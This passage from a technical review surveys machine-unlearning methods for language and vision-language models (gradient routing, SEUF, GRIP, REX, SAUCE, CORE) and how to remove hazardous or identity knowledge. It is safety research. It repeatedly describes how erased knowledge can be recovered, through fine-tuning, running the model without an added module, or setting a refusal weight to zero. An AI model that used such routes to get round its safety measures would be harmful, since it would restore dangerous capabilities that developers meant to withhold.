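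Rarity is also a problem. If weapon components make up 0.01% of the images, they are 25 times rarer than each of GRAM's domains. A developer could show the model the labelled images more often, as Roland and colleagues did with their hazardous text. The developer would also have to route manuals and captions, because a vision-language model can learn what a component is from text. The vision encoder would have to be trained with routing too, instead of starting from a finished one such as CLIP.

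A private person usually asks for removal after training, when it is too late to assign them a module. Preparing a module for everyone in advance isn't realistic either, since Roland and colleagues tested at most 20 removable categories. A developer could route all face identification into one module, but deleting it would also take the ability away from picture archivists and blind users. The key-value bottleneck handles requests made after training much better, because it needs the person's pictures only at the time of removal, but its weakness is the encoder.

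The large-scale successes are all on text, and the digit experiment gives a reason to expect less from images. A language model trained without virology texts lacks many facts that it can't work out from other text, whereas an image model trained without pictures of firing pins already has most of the features it needs to recognise one and may need only a few labelled photographs to learn the rest. Gradient routing could then remove the category and still offer little protection, because even a model that never had the category could learn it from a few examples. A developer can measure this before building any modules by training a small image model without weapon pictures, then counting how many labelled ones it needs to learn the category.

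## Erasing or relocating knowledge in models that already have experts

Gradient routing has to be used from the start of training, but a developer who wants to remove an ability usually has a finished model already. If that model is a mixture of experts, its existing structure might make removal easier. Some researchers confine unlearning to the experts that process hazardous text. A more recent method adds new experts, tries to move the hazardous knowledge into them and then deletes them. The main studies all used language models and text.

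### WMDP and its chance level

These studies measure hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark from Li and colleagues. Every question has four options, so a model that guesses scores about 25%. The questions cover knowledge that leads up to, is closely related to or is a component of truly dangerous information, but not the dangerous information itself. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question.

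Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan. A low score after unlearning is weaker evidence that the knowledge is missing, because unlearning can lower the score by suppressing knowledge without removing it.

Researchers usually pair WMDP with MMLU, a four-option test of general knowledge across many academic subjects. Ideally, unlearning lowers the WMDP score to 25%, the score expected from guessing, and leaves the MMLU score unchanged. A fall from 83.2% to 32.4% on WMDP removes 87% of the score above chance ((83.2 − 32.4)/(83.2 − 25)).

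### The router shortcut

*SEUF* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applied four standard unlearning methods to two mixture-of-experts language models and two dense ones. The mixture-of-experts models usually forgot less of the targeted knowledge and lost more general ability than the dense ones. For example, gradient ascent lowered Qwen1.5-MoE's WMDP score from 42% to 30% but also cut its MMLU score from 60% to 34%.

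To find out why, the researchers tracked which experts processed the hazardous text during unlearning. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, about six to nine of the 64 experts in each layer initially processed most of it. As unlearning continued, the routers sent more and more of the text to other experts. This router shortcut let the forget loss keep falling while knowledge remained in the original experts. It also damaged the replacement experts, which the model needs for other subjects.

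One of the study's controls shows how misleading a chance-level score can be. The researchers let gradient ascent change only the routers, so every expert kept its original weights. The WMDP score of Qwen1.5-MoE still fell to 25%. (MMLU fell to 30%, so the model had become nearly useless at everything.)

Freezing the routers doesn't prevent the shortcut. If unlearning changes experts in the lower layers, the routers above them receive different vectors and make different choices, even though their own weights are fixed. When Zhu and colleagues applied RMU to the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, the MMLU score fell to 32% with frozen routers and to 35% with trainable ones.

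### SEUF: unlearning one expert

Zhuang and colleagues' own method, SEUF, tries to keep hazardous text routed to one expert while unlearning changes that expert. It runs a sample of the forget set through the model and averages the weight that the routers give each expert. It then selects the expert with the highest average in the whole model and freezes everything except that expert and its router. Any standard unlearning method can then update those two parts.

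An extra penalty, the anchor loss, discourages the router from shifting weight away from the chosen expert. It is the sum of squared differences between the router's weights and their targets, which are 1 for the chosen expert and 0 for the others. Suppose a layer has four experts and SEUF has chosen expert 1. Weights of 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 give a penalty of 0.14. If the weights shift to 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0, the penalty rises to 1.26.

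SEUF changes only 0.06% of the parameters in these two models and preserves far more general ability. On Qwen1.5-MoE, RMU brought WMDP to about the same score with SEUF (25%) as without it (26%), but MMLU was 54% with SEUF and 36% without it.

It's less clear that the method works by finding where the knowledge is. The researchers also ran RMU on a randomly chosen expert. On Qwen1.5-MoE, this lowered the WMDP score only to 35%, which supports their way of selecting an expert. But on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, it lowered the score to 27%, slightly below the 29% with the selected expert, and MMLU was only about two points worse. As with the dense models that Hase and colleagues edited, a successful edit is weak evidence of where the knowledge is.

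Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, object that one expert is too few because hazardous text relies on several. They also point out that the retain loss protects an expert only when retain-set text reaches it. Suppose an expert handles 30% of the tokens in the forget set and 2% of those in the retain set. If the two losses have equal weight and average gradients of equal size, the pressure on that expert to forget is 15 times as strong as the pressure to retain. Increasing the weight of the retain loss for every expert would over-protect those that already receive plenty of ordinary text.

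The TRACE method selects every expert that the forget set uses unusually often and trains only those. It also gives extra weight to retain-set tokens that pass through them. On Qwen1.5-MoE, the average WMDP score for biology and computer security fell from 54% to 27%, while MMLU fell from 60% to 58%. With SEUF, WMDP fell to 26%, but MMLU fell to 49%. Most of TRACE's advantage came from selecting several experts, since MMLU was already 57% without the extra weighting.

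Xie and colleagues also found that harmless text about biology and computer security took routes more like those of the hazardous text than Wikipedia articles did. Routing in these models therefore partly follows subject matter, which makes it hard to use routes to separate hazardous from harmless knowledge in the same field. A router could have the same difficulty distinguishing a firing pin from a harmless steel pin.

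### GRIP: constraining the router

GRIP, the method from Zhu and colleagues, lets unlearning change all the experts but restricts how it can change the routers. An expert's score for an input is the dot product of the expert's row in the router's matrix and the input's vector. GRIP permits a change to the row only under two conditions, which it checks on retain-set inputs:

- If an input already used the expert, the expert's score for it must stay the same.
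- If an input did not use the expert, the new score must not be high enough to bring the expert into the top k.

Suppose vectors have two numbers, and every retain-set input that uses an expert has zero as its second number, such as (4, 0) or (7, 0). An unlearning update would change the expert's row by (0.3, −0.5). GRIP removes the first part, leaving (0, −0.5), which does not change those inputs' scores. Real vectors in Qwen3-30B-A3B have 2,048 numbers, so many changes are usually still permitted. Computing the permitted change exactly would be too slow, so GRIP approximates it on small batches during training or corrects the routers once at the end.

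The researchers measure routing stability as the number of experts an input uses both before and after unlearning, divided by the total number of different experts it uses across the two. The model uses eight experts per layer, so if three stay the same, the stability is 3/13, or 0.23. In the worst case, ordinary unlearning reduced stability to 0.21. GRIP kept it at 0.94 or above in every test, so nearly all the expert choices stayed the same. With RMU as the unlearning method, the model scored 65% on MMLU with GRIP and 35% without it. The original model scored about 70%.

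The researchers measured stability on the retain set, so it indicates how well GRIP protects ordinary abilities, not how much hazardous knowledge it erases. To assess erasure, they tested whether someone with full access to the weights could recover answers that the change in routing had hidden. Their recovery attempt raised the computer-security score by 11 percentage points after ordinary unlearning, by 8 after SEUF and by 3 after GRIP.

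The 11-point recovery brought the score only to 37%. Qwen1.5-MoE, an older and smaller model, scores 42% on the same questions before any unlearning. If Qwen3-30B-A3B started at least that high, ordinary unlearning must have done more than hide knowledge behind the router, and the shortcut probably accounts for only part of the fall in the score.

GRIP differs from SEUF in having a stricter router constraint and in being free to change every active expert, and a further experiment tested these differences separately. With the strict constraint, 7 points remained recoverable when only one expert was changed, and 3 when all were. Changing all the experts without the strict constraint barely reduced how much was recoverable, and it lowered the MMLU score. Zhuang and colleagues may have found that unlearning one expert worked best because they were measuring general ability and their weaker penalty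 couldn't keep the routing steady when many experts changed.

The 3-point result doesn't establish removal, because this test involved no further training.

### REX: moving knowledge into new experts

In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) try to give a finished model a part that holds the hazardous knowledge and can be deleted, as gradient routing does for a new model. They tested their method, REX, on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Intern-S2 and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. REX adds eight experts to every expert layer. Qwen3.5 has 40 such layers with 256 experts each, so it gains 320 experts beyond its original 10,240.

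**Choosing what to copy.** The new experts begin as copies of existing ones. REX scores each expert by how often the router selects it for hazardous text minus how often the router selects it for general text, then copies the eight highest-scoring experts in each layer. An expert selected for 60% of hazardous tokens and 58% of general ones scores only 2 points, so it is probably a generalist. One selected for 25% and 3% scores 22 points and is a better candidate. REX then weakens the originals, halving their strength in the Qwen3.5 biology experiment. At full strength the originals would compete with their copies for hazardous text, and at zero the model would lose too much general ability.

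**Masking gradients.** During the next stage of training, hazardous text updates only the new experts, and general text updates only the original ones. Both update the routers. REX also blocks the new experts while the model processes general text, so that the original experts learn to work without them. The method is meant to let hazardous knowledge in the original experts fade, because nothing reinforces it.

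Two additional losses steer hazardous text to the new experts and general text away from them. One penalises the model if the new experts get too little of the routing weight on hazardous text (under 75% for Qwen3.5) or more than 2% on general text. The other keeps their scores on general text below the level needed to be selected. On biology text, the new experts' share of the routing weight rose from 17–27% to 65–76% across the three models.

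**Excision and cleanup.** The developer deletes the new experts and their rows in the routers. RMU then disrupts hazardous knowledge in the remaining experts of three early layers.

**Fine-tuning.** Before releasing the model, the developer puts the new experts back and trains the whole model to follow instructions. Any hazardous knowledge that this training strengthens should collect mainly in the new experts, which the developer then deletes again. Approved users can receive the version that still has them.

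The term "relocation" overstates what happened in some of these experiments. In four of the six combinations of model and subject, including biology on Qwen3.5, the settings kept the copied experts fixed during the relocation stage, so those experts learned nothing new. The method copied experts that already handled the subject, weakened the originals and redirected traffic to the copies.

### How much knowledge leaves with the experts

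The table shows WMDP biology scores at each stage. "Fine-tuning" means training on 250 million tokens of general instructions with the life-science material removed.

| Version of the model | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| After relocation, new experts present | 81.8% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
| New experts deleted | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| New experts deleted, then RMU cleanup | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
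| Cleaned model, fine-tuned with new experts present, then deleted | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |
| Cleaned model, fine-tuned without new experts | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| RMU alone | 44.1% | 37.4% | 29.2% |
| RMU alone, then fine-tuned | 78.3% | 82.0% | 60.8% |

REX lowered Qwen3.5's hazardous score from 83.2% to 32.4%, and fine-tuning raised it to 42.8%. RMU alone lowered the score to 44.1%, but fine-tuning raised it to 78.3%, close to the original. REX also ended with the lowest hazardous score of the usable methods on the other two models, and on computer security as well as biology.

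But deleting the experts accounts for less than half of the initial fall. On Intern-S2, deletion lowered the score from 79.4% to 64.3%, and cleanup then lowered it to 29.6%. On Gemma 4, deletion lowered the score by only 6 points in biology and 1.5 in computer security. The new experts carried at least 65% of the routing weight on biology text, yet the models could still answer most biology questions without them. This is direct evidence that inputs on a topic can share a route without the knowledge being stored there, even when researchers built the route on purpose.

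A control on Intern-S2 shows that the new experts hold something specific. Jin and colleagues kept the new experts and deleted eight random original experts from each layer. Across five random choices, the average biology score was 78.9%, almost the same as before. Deleting the new experts instead lowered it to 64.3%, with about the same MMLU score, so the effect depends on which experts are deleted. This is an easy comparison, though, because eight random experts out of 256 normally handle very little of the biology text. A harder one would delete the eight experts that handle the most biology text in the original model, without any relocation. That would show how much REX's extra training adds beyond cutting the existing route.

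The researchers tested simpler versions of REX on Intern-S2. The score after deletion was 68.4% without the routing losses and the block on new experts, compared with 64.3% for the full method. Deletion itself lowered the score by 14 to 16 points in every version, so the additional components made only a modest difference.

### What fine-tuning brings back

The 42.8% result depends on who does the fine-tuning. The developer can attach the new experts, train the model and delete them again, but someone who downloads the public model doesn't have them. In the closest test of that person's situation, the cleaned model was fine-tuned without the new experts, and its biology score returned to 63.0% on Qwen3.5 and 64.6% on Intern-S2.

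Those figures almost exactly match the scores after deletion alone, 62.9% and 64.3%. Ordinary fine-tuning seems to have undone the cleanup but not the effect of deletion. The training data contained no life-science subsets, so the model is unlikely to have relearned the biology. The cleanup must have suppressed much of that knowledge rather than erased it. Gemma 4 is a partial exception, since its score rose to only 55.7%, compared with 70.2% without cleanup.

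The effect of deletion is more promising. After the same fine-tuning, the original Qwen3.5 scored 84.0%. The score with REX was still 21 points lower, a reduction of about a third of the original's above-chance score. All the other usable methods did worse. In computer security, Qwen3.5 scored 35.9% after fine-tuning without the new experts, while the original scored 55.3% after the same training.

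These tests used ordinary instruction data, but an attacker would probably train on biology. The comparison also lacks a model that never learned the hazardous material. Shilov et al. and Roland et al. included such models, so their evidence for removal is stronger.

### The cost to neighbouring knowledge

MMLU scores fell by only 4 to 6 points overall after REX removed biology, but the loss was concentrated in ten biology and health subjects, which make up 15% of the questions and accounted for 57% to 75% of the drop. On Intern-S2, accuracy in those subjects fell from 88.7% to 68.2%, while accuracy in all the others fell from 84.4% to 83.2%. Later fine-tuning brought accuracy in the biology and health subjects back up to 76.8%.

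A model that has lost 20 points in medicine and biology would be a poor assistant for a nurse or a biology student. Removing knowledge of weapon components could cause a similar loss, leaving a model that can still tell a jellyfish from a castle but confuses valves, springs and machine tools. An average over all object categories would hide that loss, so a developer would need to test the model separately on harmless parts that resemble weapon components.

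When the researchers applied the cleanup step to the original Intern-S2 without relocation or deletion, accuracy in the neighbouring subjects stayed at 85.8%, while the hazardous score fell to 33.3%. Jin and colleagues interpret this as evidence that RMU merely suppresses answers to the target questions. The hazardous score's rebound to 81.0% after fine-tuning supports that interpretation. But developers are left to choose between a precise method that doesn't last and a more durable one that damages the neighbouring subjects. Some of that damage may be unavoidable if both kinds of knowledge rely on the same facts.

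Deleting units smaller than whole experts might reduce the damage to other knowledge. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) ranked individual neurons by their importance to a domain and deleted the highest-ranked ones. In all six models tested, deleting the neurons for code reduced scores on two programming tests to 0.4% or less. This shows that the neurons were necessary for programming, but it doesn't show that deleting them would spare other abilities, because other domains also used some of them.

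### What an image version would need

None of the four main studies tested image recognition. At least one model in the REX experiments, Gemma 4, accepts images, so someone could compare its responses to photographs before and after the deletion. That comparison alone would not be enough to test whether visual knowledge had been removed.

A developer would have to use images as well as text to choose the source experts. *MoIIE* (2025) describes a vision-language model with separate routers for image and text tokens. Some of its experts process only images, some only text and some both, so a search using the text of weapons manuals could never select an image-only expert. The image-only experts in Qwen3-VL would pose a similar problem.

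Labels are also harder to assign for images. REX treats every token in a hazardous document as hazardous. In a photograph of a firing pin on a workbench, most of the tokens may show the bench, and the model would then learn to route benches to the new experts. The developer would need to mark which patches show the firing pin, or pair each photograph with a similar one that shows a harmless part in the same setting.

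The method may also need too much data. REX's relocation stage processed 164 million tokens of hazardous biology text for Qwen3.5, and 7 million tokens for computer security. At 256 tokens per photograph, these equal about 640,000 and 27,000 photographs, counting repeats. A developer might gather 27,000 photographs of weapon components. The method looks impractical for a private person with a few dozen pictures, and adding eight experts per layer for each removal request would be absurd.

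*Words Before Pixels* (2026) proposes an unlearning method for vision-language models that chooses, for each example, whether to train on the image and text together or on a text version alone. It uses text alone for the examples that would otherwise most disturb the visual part of the model, but the paper finds that other examples still need the image. Using text this way would help protect general vision. However, knowledge of weapon components may be in the visual part, and training that avoids disturbing that part could remove a component's name while leaving the model able to recognize the component.

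The vision encoder is probably the biggest obstacle to applying REX to images. REX leaves the attention layers and other shared parameters frozen during relocation, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that some hazardous knowledge remains there. The vision encoder would likewise keep any features that distinguish firing pins from other pins. An image version would therefore also have to change the encoder or use one with its own removable experts.

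Finally, researchers would need a visual counterpart to WMDP. Each question could show a photograph of a component and offer four names, so the chance level would again be 25%. A matching set of questions would cover harmless parts. A model could too easily pass a multiple-choice test by suppressing knowledge it still has, so researchers would also need open-ended identification, probes on the encoder and relearning tests.

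## Erasing objects and harmful concepts from vision-language models

When a vision-language model names a weapon part in a photograph, the vision encoder turns the photograph into vectors, a small network called the connector converts these into vectors the language model can process, and the language model writes the answer. The knowledge to remove could lie in any of these three components. *Words Before Pixels* adds that it could also lie in the learned association between images and answers, which may span all three. The main studies here used models without experts to delete, so researchers had to find the relevant components, features or paths themselves.

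### Encoder, connector or language model

According to *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025), the encoder and connector mainly identify what is in the picture, and the language model supplies the facts about it. If so, a developer could stop a model from recognising firing pins by retraining only the encoder and connector. Freezing the language model would preserve most of its text-based knowledge about firing pins.

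The evidence for this approach is mixed. In *MMUnlearner*, Huo, Yan and colleagues (2025) found that retraining only the visual components gave a worse balance between forgetting and general ability than retraining the whole model. But their own method shows that visual knowledge can be removed while related textual knowledge is kept. In one example, the edited model wrongly identified a pictured fictional architect as a marine biologist, but still gave her correct year of birth when asked in text. Four standard methods did the opposite, keeping the profession and getting the year wrong.

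Unlearning can also damage the connector. *SineProject* (2026) traced models' frequent refusal of harmless questions after unlearning to this component. During unlearning, the connector becomes extremely sensitive to some changes in its input and barely responsive to others, so images and text no longer line up properly. The paper's proposed fix is to freeze the connector and train extra parameters alongside it. A model that stops naming weapon parts may therefore have a damaged connector but an encoder that can still tell the parts apart.

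### Whether erasure carries over between text and images

If the hazardous knowledge is in the language model, a developer might be able to erase it using only text, which is much easier to collect than labelled photographs. In *Can Textual Unlearning Solve Cross-Modality Safety Alignment?*, Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024) reported that unlearning harmful text in the language model alone made the full vision-language model safer too.

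*One Modality to Forget Them All* (Balaji, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested the transfer in both directions on three models that connect images to the language model in different ways. LLaVA-1.5 passes image vectors through a small two-layer network, InstructBLIP compresses each image into 32 vectors, and IDEFICS feeds image information into the language model through extra attention layers. The unlearning procedure made harmful answers less likely and a standard refusal more likely, while keeping the model's behaviour on harmless inputs close to the original.

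The table gives the share of replies that an automatic safety classifier judged harmful after unlearning.

| Forget set | Test | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP | IDEFICS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Standard pictures of written requests | under 0.5% | under 0.5% | under 0.5% |
| Text | 90 pictures of written requests in varied styles | 16% | 19% | 39% |
| Images | Text questions | 14% | 3% | 10% |

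The figures for the last row were 36%, 15% and 32% before unlearning, so erasure with images only partly carried over to text in LLaVA and IDEFICS.

Transfer from text to images appears excellent in the first row, where the test images were pictures of harmful requests written out as text. Reading such a request is very different from recognising a firing pin. Once the encoder has read the words, the language model handles them much as it would typed ones, so erasure in text has a good chance of working. The second row shows that even this transfer was fragile. Some of those 90 pictures also changed the wording, for example by using role-play or another language, so the appearance of the text may only partly explain the fragility.

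The true rates of unsafe replies are probably higher than those in the table. When Balaji and colleagues compared the classifier with human judges, it missed about half of the unsafe replies overall and 74% of those from unlearned models. A cruder measure, the share of replies containing no refusal, was 58–69% on the varied pictures, but some of those replies were gibberish.

The researchers reduced the leakage by confining unlearning to the parts of the network that most affected the other kind of input. The classifier then judged at most 1.4% of replies to the text questions to be harmful, and none of the replies to the varied pictures. But even at its best setting, LLaVA failed to refuse 47% of those pictures.

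Balaji and colleagues repeated the unlearning on images while training only the encoder, the connector, the language model, or the connector and language model together. Training the language model alone reduced harmful replies to images the most in all three models. It was also the only component that, when trained alone, produced an effect that carried over to text. They conclude that the harmful behaviour lies in the language model and that safety unlearning does not require changing the encoder.

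That conclusion is reasonable for harmful advice, which the language model composes, but it doesn't follow for recognition. A text question to LLaVA never passes through the encoder or connector, so changing those components could not have affected the answer. A model can also name a metal part only if its encoder distinguishes that part from similar ones, and this experiment did not measure whether it does.

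The researchers also compared the models' internal vectors before and after unlearning. In LLaVA, unlearning on text cut the compliance rate for harmful images from 86% to 1%, but the model's vectors for those images hardly changed (their similarity was 0.95, where 1 means identical). The researchers describe this as a shift in the model's output decision, which this report calls suppression.

### Changing features in the encoder

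To stop a model from recognising an object, it makes sense to start with the encoder. Li, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *SAUCE*, did this with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each internal vector as a combination of many features, only a few of them active at once. Their method has three steps:

1. **Train the autoencoder.** It learns from ImageNet photographs, using vectors from the encoder's next-to-last layer. In LLaVA-1.5, it turns each vector of 1,024 numbers into 65,536 features.
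2. **Find the target's features.** The developer runs pictures with and without the target through the encoder, then compares each feature's share of the total activity. A feature that supplies 3% of the activity in pictures of cannons and 0.1% in other pictures scores 2.9 percentage points. The method selects the features with the highest scores.
3. **Reverse them.** Whenever the model processes an image, the method multiplies the selected features by −0.5, so an activity of 4 becomes −2. It then converts the features back into an ordinary vector and passes that to the next layer.

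The researchers tested 60 concepts on LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 3.2 Vision, using 200 pictures per concept to select the features. Half of the concepts were objects or sports, including only one weapon ("cannon"), and the rest were colours, emotions and materials.

For the objects and sports, LLaVA-1.5 stopped mentioning the target in 86% of descriptions and gave the desired answer to 92% of yes-or-no questions about it. It retained 91% of the other concepts in the same group. Llama 3.2 Vision did slightly better on all three measures. The competing method that did best on LLaVA's descriptions retrained the model to prefer refusing, and it scored 75%, 78% and 85% on the same three measures.

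The other objects included woks, starfish and bookcases, which look nothing like a cannon. A better test of collateral loss would have included objects with a similar shape, such as drainpipes and telescopes.

After the researchers suppressed "bird", LLaVA described a bird on a branch as a cat, and after they suppressed "fish", it described a fish as a large, odd-shaped object. A developer would want the second kind of answer for a weapon part, because it indicates that something is there without naming it. A confident wrong name could be dangerous for a bomb-disposal officer.

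SAUCE leaves the model's weights unchanged, so anyone who has them can run the model without the autoencoder and recover the erased concept of a cannon. Li, Geng and colleagues tested two other attacks that left the autoencoder in place, translating the questions into Chinese and storing the model's weights at lower precision. These weakened the forgetting by about 5%.

*ICED* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead changes the weights of CLIP's encoder, aiming to remove one concept from a picture's representation while preserving everything else. ChatGPT first lists the objects, attributes and backgrounds that appear in the forget set. The method then approximates each picture's vector as a weighted sum of the vectors for those words, using as few words as possible and no negative weights. For example, a picture might be represented as 0.6 "rifle bolt", 0.5 "steel" and 0.3 "workbench". The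 method sets the weights of the target and its synonyms to zero and trains the encoder towards the vector that remains. An additional loss pushes the target apart from the rest of the picture, and another preserves the match between images and text in the retain set.

A theorem in the paper bounds how much this kind of subtraction changes a picture's scores. Suppose the target's word vectors have a similarity of at least α to a query for the target and at most η to another query. If the target's weights in the picture add up to w, subtracting the target lowers the picture's score for the target query by at least αw and changes its score for the other query by at most ηw. For example, with w = 0.6, α = 0.8 and η = 0.1, the target query's score falls by at least 0.48 and the other query's score changes by at most 0.06.

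The value of η might be 0.1 for a query such as "workbench" but 0.7 for "steel pin", in which case the score for that harmless object could change by up to 0.42. The theorem also does not guarantee that the target is completely removed. If "steel" and "workbench" each have a similarity of up to 0.3 to the target query, their combined weight of 0.8 can still contribute 0.24 to the target's score. Any part of the image that the word list did not capture can add more. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that selective unlearning is harder when concepts overlap.

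They tested the method on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet classes arranged in 17 families, forgetting one subgroup in each family and keeping three related ones. This is a better test of collateral loss than SAUCE's, because the retained classes resemble the forgotten ones. They report that the method balanced forgetting and retention better than seven existing methods. Like the earlier class-removal test on CLIP, the test of forgetting relied on class names, so it can't show whether a new classifier could still recognize the forgotten classes from the encoder's features. Training also used very small steps, so the edited encoder probably stayed close to the original.

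### Removing one object from a crowded scene

A picture of a single object reveals little about what else a model has lost. Object detection is more demanding, because the model must find every object in a scene and draw a box around each one. *Unlearning without Forgetting* studied detectors that search for whatever a user names in text. Its detection test for a single forgotten class used about 4,900 images, with an average of seven labelled regions each.

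*Unlearning without Forgetting* (2026) scores detectors by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects with fewer false detections. The table shows the results of forgetting one of 100 classes. The detection head is the final part of the network and produces the boxes and labels. NPO is a standard unlearning method, and SafeDetect is the paper's own method.

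| Version of the detector | Forgotten class | Other classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.0 | 20.7 |
| NPO, changing only the detection head | 55.3 | 21.4 |
| NPO, changing many deeper layers too | 50.5 | 15.2 |
| SafeDetect, changing the same deeper layers | 17.8 | 16.6 |

Changing only the head achieved almost nothing. The paper presents this as evidence that developers need to change a detector's internal representations. However, the deeper NPO run also used more training and a different setting, so depth may not explain the whole difference.

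SafeDetect resembles GRIP, the method that restricts changes to a router. It finds which directions in the detector's internal vectors the retained classes use, then removes those directions from every update. This made forgetting far more effective, but not complete. The forgotten class had been unusually easy to detect, and after losing 69% of its score it was still slightly easier to detect than the average retained class. The retained classes lost a fifth of their score.

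Performance on a separate detection benchmark improved slightly when SafeDetect protected 500 classes instead of about 100, but worsened with 1,000 and again with 5,000. Each protected class leaves fewer directions in which the network can safely change. This is a serious problem for general-purpose models, which recognise many thousands of kinds of object.

### Tracing paths through the network

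Changing one layer may fail to erase a concept because information about it can reach the output by another path. *Cross-Modal Unlearning via Influential Neuron Path Editing in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) argues that methods that score neurons individually miss the flow between layers that connects images with text, so the model forgets inconsistently across the two.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TraceRouter*, tried to block a whole path. Despite its name, the method does not need a mixture of experts. It reconstructs a path in a finished network as follows:

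1. Compare the model's attention on matched harmful and harmless prompts to find the earliest layer where the harmful idea stands out.
2. Use a sparse autoencoder to find the features in that layer that respond mainly to the harmful prompts, and trace them back to ordinary neurons.
3. Set those neurons to zero and measure how much each neuron in later layers changes. The path consists of the later neurons that change most, with extra weight for those that are often and strongly active.
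4. Multiply activity along the path by 1 − λ whenever the model runs.

Setting λ = 1 reduces the path's activity to zero. For the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4, the best setting was λ = 2, which reverses the sign of the activity, so 3 becomes −3. Values above 2 began to alter the people and backgrounds in the pictures.

The method raised LLaVA-1.5's rate of safe replies to pictures containing written harmful requests from 49% to 99.6%. The model's score on a general test of visual understanding fell only slightly, from 47.5% to 47.2%. The score of MiniGPT-4, another vision-language model, fell by just as little.

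The best evidence that the paths matter comes from image generation. Stable Diffusion avoided producing nudity in 82% of tests before any change and in 99% with the chosen path suppressed. Suppressing random paths of the same strength lowered the figure to 69%, and amplifying the chosen path lowered it to 72%. The model's output therefore depends on this particular path, but about a quarter of one set of adversarial prompts still succeeded when it was suppressed, so the model can also produce such pictures in other ways.

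Shi and colleagues measured refusals and unsafe pictures, but did not test whether a vision-language model could still recognise an object. Adapting the method to objects would take some work, because it finds its starting layer by looking for attention between a sensitive adjective and a noun, such as "naked" and "woman". A photograph of a metal part with the question "What is this?" contains no such pair. Like SAUCE, the method leaves the original weights unchanged.

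### Experts that refuse

*Which Concepts to Forget and How to Refuse?* (Jin, Han and Kim, 2026) comes closer to category-level routing. Its method, CORE, adds 20 experts called refusers to the connector, and a router sends each forbidden category to the refusers that suit it.

For every category, a language model writes short descriptions of what such images show and what users might ask about them. Small added networks measure how well an incoming image and question fit each description. Another network, trained to tell the forbidden categories apart, reduces the influence of irrelevant descriptions. The router uses the result to choose two refusers, whose combined output R(x) changes what the language model receives:

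P(x) + βR(x).

Here P(x) is the output of the original connector, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how closely the input resembles anything on the forbidden list. For a picture of a cat, β should be near 0, and the model answers much as before. For a forbidden weapon, β should be high, and the added signal steers the language model towards a suitable refusal.

The researchers gave a model 16 removal requests one after another. Twelve came from the safety benchmark in *SafeEraser* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025), which covers six types of harm, including weapons. The other four each covered 20 ordinary image classes. After the last request, the model refused 91% of the forbidden inputs appropriately and answered 88% of the permitted ones. It kept 97% of its original score on general tests. In a separate run, the model answered 93% of permitted inputs with β and only 8% without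 it.

CORE is designed to suppress knowledge rather than remove it. The encoder, connector and language model keep their original weights, and setting β to zero restores the original model exactly. CORE also adds some hazardous knowledge, since it has to recognise a forbidden weapon before it can refuse to discuss it. Someone with the weights could ignore the refusal and read the category from the network trained to distinguish the categories.

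A company that keeps the weights on its own servers could still find this useful, because it could switch off the refusers for customs officers and leave them on for everyone else without maintaining two models. The drawback is that the model refuses about one permitted question in eight.

### Tests involving weapons

None of these studies reports a result for weapon components. The closest targets are whole weapons, namely the cannon in SAUCE and the rifles and revolvers in the earlier experiment that removed classes from CLIP. A whole weapon has a distinctive outline, so it is probably easier to separate from harmless objects than a spring or a pin.

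Safety benchmarks cover weapons more broadly, but they mostly measure unsafe behaviour rather than the ability to recognise dangerous objects. A model can refuse to explain how to build a bomb and still identify the detonator in a photograph. *SafeEraser* contains 3,000 images and 28,800 question-and-answer pairs for testing whether a model has unlearned unsafe behaviour. Balaji and colleagues wrote text questions about firearms and explosives that ask for things like instructions.

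Some training data may even reinforce recognition. *On the Role of Vision and Language in Harmful Response Generation* (2026), which unlearns harmful content component by component, uses artificial pictures of harmful activities. Each picture comes with harmful questions, such as which equipment the activity requires, and neutral ones, such as which objects are visible on the right side. The neutral answers are examples of what the model should keep. If a picture shows a man assembling a rifle, this training discourages the model from explaining the procedure but encourages it to keep naming the parts on the table.

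## Erasing the recognition of particular people

Recognition of a private person is harder to remove than recognition of a category of object. A weapon component usually has a typical shape or use, whereas all faces have the same parts in roughly the same places and differ only in fine detail. If a model sends all faces through the same experts, that route doesn't distinguish one person from another. Deleting it would make the model worse at processing faces in general and, judging by the lesion study of face-selective units, at recognising other things such as dogs.

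Recognising someone can involve three separate abilities. Perception covers what any onlooker could see, such as glasses or a smile. Matching means judging whether two photographs show the same person, even without knowing who it is. Linking connects a face to a name, an address or other facts. A stranger who wants to identify a train passenger needs a model that can link, but matching is enough if they also have a collection of labelled photographs.

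Some evidence suggests that a developer can stop a model from linking a picture to a person's identity while preserving its perception. In *AIM*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026) taught two vision-language models facts about invented people and examined the models' internal vectors just before each answer. Questions about identity occupied a different region from questions about perception, but only after the teaching. The researchers then trained a pattern that, when added to a picture, made the models refuse four identity questions. On eleven other identity questions, LLaVA-1.5 refused every time and Qwen3-VL refused 85% of the time. On perception questions about the same pictures, LLaVA refused 10% of the time and Qwen3-VL never refused, though LLaVA's answers kept their original meaning 63% of the time.

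### FIUBench and the use of invented people

Researchers usually test such erasure on invented people. Facts about a real private person are rare in training data, and researchers can't easily tell whether a trained model has learned them. With invented people, they can teach a model the facts and then check whether unlearning removes them. They can also make a reference model with little compute, because they only have to repeat the short teaching stage without the people to be forgotten.

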